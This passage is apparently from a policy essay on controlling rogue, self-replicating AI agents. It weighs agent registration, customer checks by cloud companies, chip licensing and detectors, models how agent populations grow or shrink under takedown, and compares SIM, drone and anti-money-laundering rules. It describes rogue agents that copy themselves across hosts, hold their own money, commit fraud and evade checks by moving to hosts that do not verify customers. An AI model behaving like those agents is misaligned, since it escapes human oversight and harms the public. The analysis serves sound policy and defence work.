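Attackers can also use open-weight models and remove their safeguards. In this case, banning such models would have slowed the defence without stopping the attack, because the attacking models belonged to OpenAI. A criminal or a self-sovereign agent might well depend on open weights, so a ban could be more useful against a future attack. AI companies could avoid some of the problem by giving trusted investigators a less restricted service, but the companies would then decide whom to trust.

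### What banks, cloud companies and software maintainers would do

The main change for a bank would be to treat an agent as a new kind of customer or representative. It would ask for an identifier before opening an account, require proof of authority for large transfers, and have a procedure for freezing the account if the agent went rogue. Better fraud checks would also reduce what a criminal agent could earn, making it harder for it to cover its running costs.

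Cloud companies would stop renting large amounts of computing power to anonymous customers. They would also have to defend their own machines, as Hugging Face did after agents spread through its systems over a weekend. The company closed the flaws that let a dataset run code, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It also changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. It advises others to choose a capable model and have it ready on their own hardware before an attack.

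Software maintainers, who look after shared code, have the hardest job. Many are volunteers, and a flaw in their code can affect thousands of companies. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* (2026) describes using the company's Mythos Preview model to search thousands of open-source projects for security flaws, which turned out to be much easier to find than to fix.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings from Anthropic's Glasswing project by early November. Anthropic had made 7,349 of them public and marked 217 as fixed, or about 0.6% of all findings. Since September it had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Some reports also wasted maintainers' time. The project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports it received from Anthropic's scanner.

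GitHub and Microsoft ran a pilot to reduce this burden. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how the companies condensed thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked, private reports for six projects. These reports are more useful to a volunteer than a long list of possible bugs, but somebody still has to check the findings and write the fixes.

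### Whether defenders can keep up

Buterin's forecast about computer security assumes that developers fix the bugs they find. The Glasswing figures suggest that fixes can take a long time even when a well-funded AI company does the searching. Attackers are also getting faster. The software industry usually waits 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a fix is available, to give users time to update. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that these waiting periods are less useful now that agents can build a working attack from small public clues.

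So far, the data do not show the feared wave of attacks. VulnCheck linked 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work and found evidence of attackers using only two of them. According to CyberScoop, AI-discovered flaws played little part in attacks during the first half of 2026. But the largest AI bug-hunting projects began only in April and May, so the first half of the year is a poor guide to what comes next. Microsoft's July security update alone covered a record 622 flaws.

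Defences can improve on average while some organisations remain unprotected. *The dual-use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an attacker can use one method against thousands of weak targets, while each defender has to secure its own untidy collection of software. Small organisations and local governments may never get the tools that protect a bank. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk and that the transition will not be smooth. They want public money for testing these systems and for rewarding people who report flaws in them. They concede that the American government is bad at this work, which requires many agencies to cooperate, and that restricting a few AI companies therefore looks easier.

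Some supporters of resilience would use restrictions to gain time. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* recommends making the most of "adaptation buffers", the periods before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise presents adaptation as a complement to controls on AI development. But a few extra months would achieve little if maintainers kept fixing flaws at the rate VulnCheck found, so paying for repairs would probably do more than a short delay.

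If liability proved too weak, Buterin would accept a much stronger central power. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit every week. The aim would be to cut the world's AI computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Each permit would cover every such chip in the world, so the three bodies could not use it to punish one company or exempt one army. But any one of them could shut down all the chips by refusing to sign.

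## Whether the controls would reach agents that ignore the law

Most of the proposed controls depend on people choosing to comply. A bakery would register the agent it uses to order flour if the law required it, but someone who had released an agent to commit fraud would not, and a rogue agent would be very unlikely to register itself. Critics therefore expect registration and licensing to burden lawful users and collect data about them without stopping rogue agents.

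Mexico is having the same argument about mobile phones. El Punto Crítico's *Alertan que registro telefónico con CURP elevaría robo de identidad* (2026) quotes José Flores of the digital-rights group R3D, who says criminals won't use phone lines in their own names. He expects the compulsory phone register to lead to more identity theft, more stolen phones and a black market in SIM cards.

Critics are probably right that an agent that ignores the law would not sign up, but a rule can still restrict that agent if someone else obeys it.

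### What an agent loses by refusing

If nobody checks the register, a rogue agent can ignore it without consequence. But if cloud companies turn away unregistered customers, the agent has fewer places to run, even though nobody has caught it. Compliance by the businesses that rogue agents depend on therefore matters more than compliance by the agents themselves.

| Control | Who would mostly comply | Who would not | What refusal costs the agent |
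|---|---|---|---|
| Agent registration | People and companies whose agents deal openly with others | Rogue agents and anyone backing them | Every service that insists on an identifier, and nothing elsewhere |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Large cloud companies and their ordinary customers | Customers with something to hide; hosts outside the rule | Computing power from hosts that check |
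| Chip licensing | Chip makers and large data centres | Smugglers | Nothing directly, since an agent rents chips and does not buy them |
| Approval before a model's release | Developers in countries with the rule | Developers elsewhere | Newer models, until someone publishes similar ones |
| Duty to keep an off switch | Developers that run their own models | Anyone running a copy of the weights | Models that run on the developer's machines |
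| Monitoring | Networks and hosts, if the law requires it | Hosts outside the rule | Nothing, since monitoring does not need the agent's consent |

Controls on computing power and identity could cut an agent off from things it needs every week. Qu and colleagues also prefer to change the environment in which agents operate, for example by watching for unusual patterns in how automated customers rent servers, rather than regulate the agents themselves.

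Relying on lawsuits has the same difficulty. The White House prefers existing liability law to new rules, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, with nobody liable. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The bill would reach a company like OpenAI, but a person who launched an agent anonymously could ignore a court as easily as a requirement to register.

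Compliance costs could also increase the number of ownerless agents. An expensive registration rule would widen the price advantage that Fagan expects them to gain by avoiding tax.

### How much partial compliance achieves

Some hosts would never check their customers. That would defeat the policy only if agents could still copy themselves faster (λ_spawn) than others remove them (λ_takedown), which is Qu and colleagues' condition for the agents' survival.

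Suppose each copy produces 1.2 new ones a week on average, and the takedown rate is 1.0 a week, so that the average copy lasts a week. If both processes run continuously at constant rates, the expected number of copies after t weeks is:

N(t) = N(0) × e^((λ_spawn − λ_takedown) × t)

N(0) is the starting number and e is about 2.718. The two rates differ by 0.2, so after 26 weeks the population is e^5.2 times its original size, or about 180 times. If identity checks prevent 30% of new copies, the copying rate falls to 0.84, the difference becomes −0.16, and after 26 weeks e^−4.16 of the population remains, or about 1.6%. A thousand copies would grow to about 180,000 without the checks and shrink to about 16 with them.

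The population stops growing once the checks prevent about 17% of new copies (1 − 1.0/1.2). Preventing a smaller share only slows the growth. If the checks prevented 10%, the population would grow eightfold in half a year instead of 180-fold.

The same 30% cut achieves much less if agents copy themselves quickly. If each copy made three new ones a week, the cut would reduce that to 2.1, and the population would double every four or five days instead of every two or three. It would soon run short of servers or money either way. If each copy made only 0.8 new ones a week, the population would be dying out even without a new rule. Partial compliance therefore decides the outcome only when agents are copied at close to the rate they are lost. Nobody has measured either rate for a real population of self-sovereign agents, so nobody knows whether the two would be close.

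The rates would also change over time. Checks would first remove the copies that relied on ordinary hosts, leaving those that had found somewhere else to run. An agent that can revise its own strategy might partly recover from these losses.

### Fewer agents or none

Qu and colleagues conclude that cloud companies, platforms and governments could not prevent self-sovereign agents altogether, because an agent can spread across several hosts and countries and hold its own money. In their view, central control affects how common such agents are. They think regulation would reduce the number of agents that law-abiding people launch but would not stop anonymous launches.

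They argue this from how the technology works and give no data on the size of the effect, but their own condition for survival suggests that it could be large. The shrinking population above loses a net 16% of its copies a week. If people launched ten new agents every week, it would level off at about 63 copies (10/0.16), where losses equal launches, instead of dying out.

Whether 63 copies is acceptable depends on what each one can do. Losses from spam and fraud probably rise roughly in line with the number of agents, so making agents rare would prevent most of the harm. But if a single copy could design a pandemic virus, 63 would be far too many. Qu and colleagues make a related point about early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which were rare at first but had lasting effects. Their claim therefore weakens the argument that Bostrom's hypothesis supports, that central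 control protects against catastrophe, more than it weakens the argument that central control protects against crime.

### False alarms

Monitoring can cover agents that refuse to cooperate, because a detector can examine an agent without its consent. But rogue agents would be a tiny share of all agents, so even an accurate detector would flag many agents that are not rogue.

Suppose there are 100 million lawful agents and 1,000 rogue ones, and a detector catches 99% of the rogue agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the lawful ones. It would find 990 rogue agents and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one lawful agent in 100,000.

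At half an hour per alarm, one sweep would take about 50,000 hours, or a year's work for 25 people. A government could afford to do that once, but a weekly sweep would take more than 1,200 full-time staff, who would spend nearly all their time reading about innocent people's business.

A second detector, equally accurate and making unrelated mistakes, would cut the false alarms to about 100 and keep about 980 of the true ones. The mistakes would probably overlap, though, since a lawful agent that behaves oddly enough to trigger one detector may well trigger another. The harm from false alarms also depends on the response. A request for identification would take most owners a few minutes, but automatic shutdown based on the first detector's alarms would stop 100,000 lawful agents, some of which might be ordering medicines for a hospital.

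Registration could make the search easier even if no rogue agent registered. If 99% of lawful agents had identifiers and the detector examined only agents without them, it would search one million lawful agents and raise about 1,000 false alarms alongside its 990 true ones. This is the best answer to the objection that rogue agents would not comply. It works only if rogue agents cannot use others' identifiers. It would also make anyone who stays unregistered for privacy much more likely to attract suspicion.

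### SIM-card registration

Governments have already tried something similar with prepaid SIM cards. *User Experiences with Third-Party SIM Cards and ID Registration* (Luhanga, Sowon and colleagues, 2023) reports that 157 countries require buyers to register with official identification.

SIM registration rules have not reliably linked a card to its user. Luhanga and colleagues cite a survey of seven low- and middle-income countries in which 18% of SIM cards were in another person's name. Most people who used such cards had no official identification, so they were presumably not hiding from the police. The researchers also interviewed 72 people in Kenya and Tanzania in 2022. Most had borrowed the identity of a friend or relative, but some cards were registered without the consent of the person named. The user and the person named could then each come under suspicion for the other's crimes.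 An agent register with the same fault would sometimes lead investigators to the wrong owner.

There is little evidence that SIM registration reduces crime. Mexico introduced a register in 2009 and repealed it three years later. According to GSMA's *The Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Card Users* (2013), Mexico's senate cited a 40% rise in daily extortion calls and an 8% rise in kidnappings between 2009 and 2010. Violence in Mexico was rising anyway, so these figures cannot show whether the register increased crime or kept it from rising even faster. GSMA also has a financial interest in the question, because it represents mobile operators, which pay for registration. But official reviews elsewhere also cast doubt on the benefits. After the 2005 London bombings, a British expert group that included police and intelligence agencies concluded that compulsory registration would bring investigators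 no significant new benefits.

In the Philippines the effect of SIM registration seemed to fade. In March 2023, while registration was still under way, the telecoms regulator said that complaints about text-message scams had fallen from 1,500 a day to 100, according to Inquirer's *Text scam complaints drop since implementation of SIM registration law* (2023). Manila Bulletin's *Scam complaints declined, then surged after SIM registration* (2023) reports that complaints rose sharply after registration closed in July. Criminals may have waited for the rules to settle and then adapted, but the pattern doesn't prove this. Complaints are also an imperfect measure, since publicity about a new law can change how many people report a scam.

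Registers have helped in some cases. Biometric Update's *Nigeria struggles to utilize biometric SIM registration to ID criminals* reports that the former minister who introduced Nigeria's SIM registration policy said he knew of three kidnapping investigations in which the register had worked. He was disappointed that the authorities had not used it more.

*Implications of mandatory registration of mobile phone users in Africa* (2012) has a better design than any of these counts, but it measures the effect on ordinary users, not on crime. It followed 32 African countries from 2000 to 2010, allowing for lasting differences between them, and found that compulsory registration slowed the growth of mobile-phone use. *Missed Connections*, a law-journal article, finds that governments have justified these rules on security grounds without offering evidence that they prevent attacks.

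The evidence on compliance is stronger. Mexico is building a second register of mobile lines, and by late June 2026 only 43% of the country's 144.6 million lines were registered, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico extends cell phone registration deadline as millions remain unregistered*. The regulator then set ten cut-off dates between August and December, after which an unregistered prepaid phone can do little more than call emergency services and its own operator. The first cut-off left 4.4 million lines suspended, according to Gutiérrez's *Las telefónicas están diseñadas para conectar, no para suspender millones de líneas* (2026). Registered lines rose from 63 million in June to almost 108 million by 5 December, according to Periódico Correo's *México vincula 107 millones de líneas móviles al registro obligatorio de celulares* (2026).

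The published percentages make the rise in registration look steeper than it was. *La resistencia al registro de celulares pierde fuerza en México* (Nacinovich, 2026) reports that 91.8 million lines, or 76.5% of the total, were registered by early October, which implies that the total had shrunk to about 120 million. Even so, users registered about 45 million more lines in five months, presumably in large part because they did not want to lose service.

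Pakistan enforced its rule more strictly after an attack on a school in Peshawar by making operators verify the owner of each SIM card biometrically. Subscriptions fell from 140 million to 115 million in the year to June 2015, according to Biometric Update's *Pakistan’s biometric verification of SIMs leads to 16% decline in teledensity*. Many of the lost lines were probably spares or duplicates. A strict check can therefore remove many unverified accounts, but these figures don't measure how many belonged to terrorists.

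### Drone registration

The United States requires most drone owners to register and most drones to broadcast an identifier and their position by radio (Remote ID). An unregistered drone still flies, so a drone pilot loses much less by ignoring such rules than a phone user does.

Before Remote ID took effect, researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University used a radio sensor to track drones from one manufacturer, DJI, around Daytona Beach, Florida. General Aviation News (2020) reported that only 19 of the 271 flights they detected, or 7%, had official approval for that place and time. About a third flew above the legal height. The study covered a single area and measured permission to use the airspace, not registration, but it suggests that many people ignore an aviation rule when nothing stops the drone from taking off.

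Registered owners don't always follow the other rules either. Rupprecht Law, a firm that works with drone operators, checked registration records for four manufacturers and found that about 62% of the aircraft appeared not to comply with Remote ID. One lawyer did the count unpaid and covered only the makers he deals with most, so the figure may not hold for drones in general.

The authorities also need equipment to read the identifiers. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Drones take flight so do concerns about safety* that finding the operator is one of the biggest difficulties police face with an unauthorised drone. Local forces often knew little about Remote ID or lacked the technology to read it. The aviation regulator has since improved police access to registration data. The Department of Homeland Security planned to finish its own Remote ID app by August 2025,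 but GAO still listed its recommendation on the app as open in 2026.

Agent registration could resemble either SIM or drone registration. If banks and cloud companies refused unidentified agents, it would work like a SIM register, where compliance is high but some identifiers are in the wrong name. If websites could choose whether to read an identifier, it would be closer to drone registration. Banks' customer checks are another close parallel, because an agent needs payment services as well as servers.

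### Open-weight models and uncooperative countries

A developer cannot cut off an agent that has its own copy of an open-weight model by closing an account, and rules restricting the release of models would not remove that copy. American rules also would not bind a developer in China. At most, release rules could limit the abilities of future rogue agents, and only while developers in other countries were behind or chose not to publish their models.

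An agent that ignores the law would still need hardware and money, so the control most likely to affect it is a check by its hosting provider. If that check applied only above a threshold designed to catch the training of large models, it would miss an agent that needed only one server.

Some countries would not require or enforce these checks. Western governments have long accused Russia of tolerating ransomware gangs that attack foreigners, and a government might similarly tolerate a profitable rogue agent. GSMA describes a similar weakness in SIM registration, which people can avoid by bringing in active cards from countries that don't require it.

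Suppose hosts that check their customers would otherwise have run 80% of new copies, and they block every one. If 80% of the blocked copies then start up on other hosts, the reduction is only 16% (0.8 × 0.2). That is just under the 17% needed to stop growth in the takedown example, so the population keeps growing slowly. If half of the blocked copies find another host, the reduction is 40% and the population collapses. The share of blocked agents that can go elsewhere may therefore matter more than the share of hosts that join the scheme.

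That share would depend on how much spare capacity the other hosts had and what they charged. A host that knew its customers had nowhere else to go could raise its prices, and some agents would no longer cover their costs. Countries that make advanced chips could also sell them only to foreign data centres that agreed to check customers. This would not affect chips already abroad, and it would give the exporting governments more power over everyone else's computing.

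### Evidence that would settle the question

Mexico's timetable makes it possible to measure how many criminals a register stops and how many switch to another line. The regulator assigned cut-off dates by the last digit of the phone number, which should have nothing to do with whether the user is a criminal. Unregistered lines ending in 0 faced suspension in August, while those ending in 9 had until 31 December. Researchers could compare extortion reports for the two groups over the autumn. If reports of calls from numbers ending in 0 fell and those for numbers ending in 9 rose by the same amount, criminals had switched lines. If reports fell for 0 and stayed level for 9, the register had probably stopped some criminals, at least for a few months. If neither changed, the criminals had presumably registered in other people's names.

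A similar test could work for cloud companies. A government could introduce customer checks at different companies in random order. Before and after the checks began, authorised testers could try to rent a server without identifying themselves from a random sample of hosts at home and abroad. The results would show how many hosts refused, how often a refused tester found another host, and how much more that host charged. Detectors would need a separate trial on a large sample of agents whose owners were already known, because a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would justify a very different policy from a rate of 0.001%.

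Governments would also need to know how the rogue agents they found had obtained their servers and money. If most had rented servers from ordinary companies under false names or none, and few could find another host after being refused, customer checks could keep their numbers low even if many agents ignored the law. If most were running on their own developers' machines, as in July, neither an agent register nor checks on cloud customers would have denied them access to anything.

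## What anti-money-laundering rules achieved and what they cost

Know-your-customer proposals for computing power would have cloud companies start checking customers on the government's behalf, as banks have done for decades. The proposals borrow directly from anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks and similar businesses to look for criminals trying to make the proceeds of crime look like lawful income.

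### How the rules work

American banks have to establish the identity of anyone who opens an account, usually from a passport or driving licence. If the customer is a company, the bank also has to find out who owns and controls it. The bank then keeps records of the customer's transactions and watches for anything unusual.

Banks send the government two main kinds of report. A currency transaction report covers anyone whose cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, however innocent the reason. A suspicious activity report depends on the bank's judgement. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) explains that a bank must file one if a transaction of at least $5,000 seems to involve money from crime or an attempt to evade the rules, or if the bank can think of no reasonable explanation for it. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report.

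About 335,000 banks, casinos, money-transfer firms and other businesses file reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports in the year to September 2025. Officials searched the data more than 63.9 million times that year, and 464 federal, state and local agencies had access to FinCEN's search tool.

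A bank that reports too little can lose a great deal of money. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties that year, nearly all of it on TD Bank. A bank that reports too much loses only staff time, because the law shields it from lawsuits by the customers it reports. A cautious bank therefore files whenever:

p × F > c

A bank should file a report when pF > c, where p is the probability of a penalty for not filing, F is the size of the penalty and c is the cost of filing. If a report costs $100 to write and the penalty would be $10 million, the bank should file even if the chance of a penalty is only 1 in 50,000. Regulators usually punish a weak system rather than a single missed report, but a bank can't know in advance which omissions they will hold against it. Economists call the resulting excess of reports "crying wolf", because every unnecessary report makes the useful ones harder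 to find.

Banks may exempt some low-risk business customers from cash reports. In GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), large and regional banks said they seldom do, because an exemption takes more time, costs more and carries more legal risk than continuing to file.

### From tax evasion to terrorism

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 after hearing how powerful people and companies used secret foreign accounts to get around American law. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) describes the history since then as "a largely one-way ratchet".

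| Year | Change | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Banks must keep customer records and report large cash transactions | Congress |
| 1972 | The trigger for cash reports becomes $10,000 | Treasury |
| 1986 | Money laundering becomes a crime, and so does splitting a transaction to avoid a report | Congress |
| 1989 | The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) starts work against drug money | The G7 group of large economies |
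| 1992 | Treasury may require suspicious activity reports | Congress |
| 1994 | Money-transfer firms and similar businesses must register | Congress |
| 2001 | The Patriot Act adds terrorist finance, more businesses and stricter customer checks | Congress |
| 2013 | The rules apply to cryptocurrency businesses | FinCEN |
| 2016 | Banks must identify the people who own their company customers | FinCEN |
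| 2021 | Companies must report their owners to the government | Congress |

Several of these steps closed a gap that an earlier one had exposed. Once banks reported large cash deposits, criminals made smaller ones, so Congress banned splitting deposits to avoid the reports. As banks looked harder at their customers, dirty money moved to money-transfer firms, so Congress extended the rules to those firms.

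FATF cannot pass laws, but it has spread the rules abroad by publishing standards, arranging for countries to inspect one another and listing those that fall short. Banks elsewhere then treat customers from a listed country as risky, which gives its government a strong reason to comply.

Investigators had used bank records to trace the proceeds of crime. After the attacks of September 2001, they also wanted to find lawful money before it could fund a crime. Banks had fought hard against a duty to investigate their customers, but Judge and Kashyap write that the duty passed after the attacks without meaningful resistance, as part of a law that also widened many other surveillance powers.

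One Patriot Act power lets investigators ask thousands of banks at once whether they hold an account for a suspect. A terrorist attack made this power politically possible, but investigators now use it mostly for other crimes. By FinCEN's count, 58 of the 1,065 requests in the 2025 fiscal year concerned terrorism and the other 1,007, about 95%, concerned money laundering. This is not function creep in the strict sense, because the Act allowed both uses from the start.

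### The $10,000 threshold

The clearest case of the rules expanding without a vote is the dollar threshold for cash reports, which has not risen with inflation. In 1970 Congress left the threshold to the Treasury, which set it at $10,000 in a 1972 regulation. GAO calculates that a threshold with the same purchasing power would have been about $72,880 in 2023. The rule once caught mainly people moving very large sums, but it now catches people who pay cash for a used car. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. The free-market research group AIER argues that fixed dollar amounts have made the rules steadily more onerous.

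In the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, Congress told the Treasury to review the thresholds and report back by January 2022, but the Treasury had still not done so in July 2024. The Treasury can lower the threshold on its own authority, and in 2025 it temporarily cut it to $200 for money-transfer and cheque-cashing businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border.

The reports have also grown longer. When FinCEN redesigned the form for electronic filing, it added optional fields such as the customer's gender. Banks now fill in that field on 77% of reports, but GAO estimates that about 60% of law enforcement agencies rarely or never use it.

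### United States v. Miller

The Supreme Court made this growth much easier in 1976. Federal prosecutors had accused a man of running an untaxed whiskey business and had used subpoenas to get copies of his cheques and other records from two banks. He argued that the subpoenas were defective and the court should exclude the records. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Miller*, the banks had kept the records because the Bank Secrecy Act required it.

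The Court ruled against him. It held that a customer has no legitimate expectation of privacy in a bank's records, because he gives the information to the bank voluntarily and takes the risk that the bank will pass it on. The Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, therefore did not apply. Justice William Brennan dissented. He endorsed a California court's view that disclosure to a bank is not really voluntary, because nobody can take part in modern economic life without a bank account.

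The decision did not depend on how much information the government collected, so Congress and the Treasury could require new reports, and customers had little constitutional ground to object.

Congress restored some protection two years later. According to *Right to Financial Privacy Act*, a guide from the privacy group EPIC, the 1978 law generally requires federal agencies to notify customers and let them object before a bank hands over their records. But the law exempts reports that other statutes require, so banks can still routinely send the government cash and suspicious activity reports without the customer's knowledge.

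### How much criminal money the authorities recover

Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) is the best-known attempt to compare the rules' results with their cost. By its rough worldwide estimates, criminals take in about $3 trillion a year, the authorities recover about $3 billion of it, and banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. On these figures, the authorities recover 0.1% of criminal money, and businesses spend more than $100 for each dollar recovered. Regulators also fine businesses about $8 billion a year, more than twice what the authorities recover from criminals.

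Pol concedes that the data are poorly validated and that the findings cannot be definitive. *Ron Pol details his research* cites two earlier, higher estimates of the share recovered, 0.2% from the United Nations in 2011 and 1.1% from Europol, the EU's police agency, in 2016. If 1.1% were right for the whole world, the authorities would recover $33 billion and businesses would spend about $9 for each dollar recovered. The ratio of cost to recoveries could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but on every estimate criminals keep almost all of the money.

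A more serious problem is that recovered money may be the wrong measure of success, as it would be for police who investigate murders. Ferwerda (2018) asked officials across the European Union what anti-money-laundering policy was for and got a range of answers besides reducing money laundering. Pol replies that in that case the policy should be judged on whether it reduces serious crime, and that governments never set measurable targets for that.

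*The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, draws the most radical conclusion from Pol's figures. It argues that governments should scrap the main laws, which it says force banks to spy on their customers. The figures alone can't justify scrapping the laws, since they don't show how much crime there would be without them.

### What investigators get from the reports

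Defenders say the reports help solve crimes and deter others, and that neither benefit appears in seizure figures. The first benefit is easier to check. The US tax agency, the IRS (2026), searched the reports in 94% of its criminal cases in the 2025 fiscal year. It says that 11.7% of its investigations began with a report, and that cases using reports had a 98% conviction rate. That year, the FBI counted 2,795 convictions of people who appeared in the reports.

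The conviction rate is limited evidence of the reports' usefulness, because almost 89% of IRS investigations involved someone with a report on file, so the rate mostly describes IRS cases in general. A restaurant owner who evades tax will have cash reports on file simply because restaurants handle cash. The share of cases that began with a report is more informative, because in those cases investigators learned something from the report that they were not already looking for.

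According to FinCEN, suspicious activity reports started about nine-tenths of these cases and cash reports about a tenth. Cash reports therefore started only around 1% of all IRS investigations, although banks file more than four times as many cash reports as suspicious activity reports. GAO puts the number of investigations started by cash reports at about 35 a year between 2020 and 2022, or roughly one for every half a million cash reports filed. Reports written because a transaction looked wrong were far more likely to start a case than reports filed automatically on everybody.

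Most cash reports go unopened. GAO examined 167 million reports from 2014 to 2023 and found that law enforcement had opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's main search system. In 2023, officials opened less than 3% of the ten-year total, including reports opened through agencies' own systems. These counts could be too high or too low, because some systems record a report as opened when an investigator loads a page that includes it, and investigators can read a summary without opening the report.

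Reports can be valuable even if few of them are used. In GAO's survey of agencies with direct access, 91% called cash reports important. But about 90% said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% said this would have been about as efficient. The survey had a 60% response rate, while GAO found that FinCEN's own satisfaction surveys had response rates of 2% to 10% between 2018 and 2022.

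A higher threshold would still lose some evidence. The IRS reports that in nearly half of its investigations, the main subject had a cash report under $20,000. According to GAO, doubling both thresholds would have removed 65% of cash reports and 21% of suspicious activity reports in 2018, and police worried about losing leads.

Old data can also become more useful, and more intrusive, without any new law. GAO's *Money Laundering* (1991) found that federal agencies looked at just over 15,000 cash reports in the year to April 1991. In 2023, federal, state and local agencies opened around 4 million. The two counts use different methods, but the increase is far too large for that to explain. Cheap computing had turned paper forms into records that officials could search routinely.

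### Whether the rules deter crime

Deterrence is harder to test, since nobody can count the crimes people decided not to commit. Banks report more than 900,000 apparent attempts a year to split up cash to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, and police told GAO that these attempts often give criminals away. The rule therefore changes how criminals handle cash and makes some easier to catch, but this evidence doesn't show whether they commit fewer crimes.

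Judge and Kashyap think the system is clearly better than no rules but falls far short of what a better design could achieve. American officials lack the information to settle the matter. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that agencies usually don't record whether a report was useful. Banks therefore never learn which of their reports helped. FinCEN could learn more by doubling the cash-reporting threshold in randomly selected counties for two years and comparing how many cases police opened and solved there with the rest of the country. Some criminals would move their cash to those counties, but that would be evidence that the lower threshold had deterred them.

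### Customers the banks turn away

A bank can also avoid penalties by dropping customers who might cause trouble, which regulators call de-risking. Suppose a money-transfer firm brings a bank $20,000 in profit a year but has a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of making a transfer that leads to a $50 million penalty. The expected penalty is $50,000 a year, so the bank closes the account, even though the firm would probably never have caused a problem.

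In 2013 the British bank Barclays told many money-transfer companies that it would close their accounts, including Dahabshiil, a main channel for money that Somalis abroad send to their families. A court ordered Barclays to keep Dahabshiil's account open temporarily. In 2015 a small California bank that handled a large share of transfers from the United States to Somalia stopped serving the companies that sent the money. Somalia had hardly any working banks, so families there had few other safe ways to receive it.

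Charities that work in war zones have had similar trouble. The Charity & Security Network, which represents non-profits, surveyed American charities working abroad in 2017 and found that about two-thirds had difficulty with banks. Most of them described delayed transfers, extra paperwork or higher fees, and only about 6% had lost an account. Congress's auditors estimated in 2018 that about 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed at least one account over money-laundering risk.

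Small charities and money-transfer firms are often unprofitable customers, so surveys like these can't separate the effect of the rules from ordinary business decisions. But the rules clearly give banks a reason to drop such customers. Judge and Kashyap describe a three-way conflict between effective rules, civil liberties and access to banking, though they think the system could improve a good deal before it had to sacrifice one for another. Dropping customers can also defeat the purpose of the rules, since people who lose their accounts may carry cash or use firms that report less.

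### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

The United States has recently loosened one of these rules. In 2021 Congress required most small American companies to tell FinCEN who really owned them, so that criminals could not hide behind anonymous firms. Reporting began in 2024 amid court challenges. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) says FinCEN will also delete the information Americans have already supplied. Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

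Other changes have gone less far:

- In April 2026, FinCEN proposed that banks concentrate on higher-risk customers. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) notes that regulators would keep their heaviest penalties for serious or systemic failures to carry out a programme. This might reduce defensive reporting, because p would fall for an isolated mistake. The proposal was not yet final in August.
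- In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that the department was considering higher thresholds for both kinds of report, as PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports. It might also take account of how long a bank has known a customer.
- On 9 November, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve dropped a plan to make banks keep records of some cross-border transfers above $250. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* reports that the threshold stays at $3,000.
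- On 17 November, FinCEN proposed to end repeated ownership checks when an existing business customer opens another account.

These reforms show that a government can shrink a financial surveillance system and even delete some of its data. They also show that the system's reach depends heavily on who runs the Treasury. Congress overrode a presidential veto to pass the bill containing the company-ownership law, and the Treasury later used its exemption power to remove American companies from the law's scope. A later Treasury could presumably reverse this with a new rule, but it would have to collect the deleted information again.

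### What carries over to computing power and agents

Cloud companies would have almost the same incentive to over-report as banks. If a government fined them for missing a dangerous customer but never for reporting a harmless one, they would report many harmless ones. FinCEN's figures are a reason to ask for reports only when staff have specific grounds for suspicion. The law could also require the agency receiving the reports to record which ones helped, and the duty to report could lapse if few did.

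De-risking would carry over to cloud computing too. A cloud company earns little from a student, a small charity or a start-up in a poor country, and might refuse them all to avoid having to check them. An independent researcher who studies dangerous AI behaviour could look especially suspicious. A customer with an unusual computing job also has far fewer alternatives than someone dropped by a bank, who can try thousands of others.

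A fixed threshold for computing power would tighten much faster than the $10,000 rule did. If the price of a given amount of computing fell by 30% a year, a job that cost $50 million today would cost about $1.4 million in ten years. A rule written for a few large AI companies would then cover fairly small firms. Raising the threshold automatically would prevent this, but it might exempt dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. A threshold that expired unless the legislature renewed it would at least require a vote to keep it.

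Under *Miller*, a cloud customer's name and billing records would probably have little constitutional protection. In 2018 the Supreme Court declined to extend *Miller* to records of where a mobile phone has been, because they reveal so much about a person's life. Courts could apply either ruling to detailed logs of what someone's AI agents do all day.

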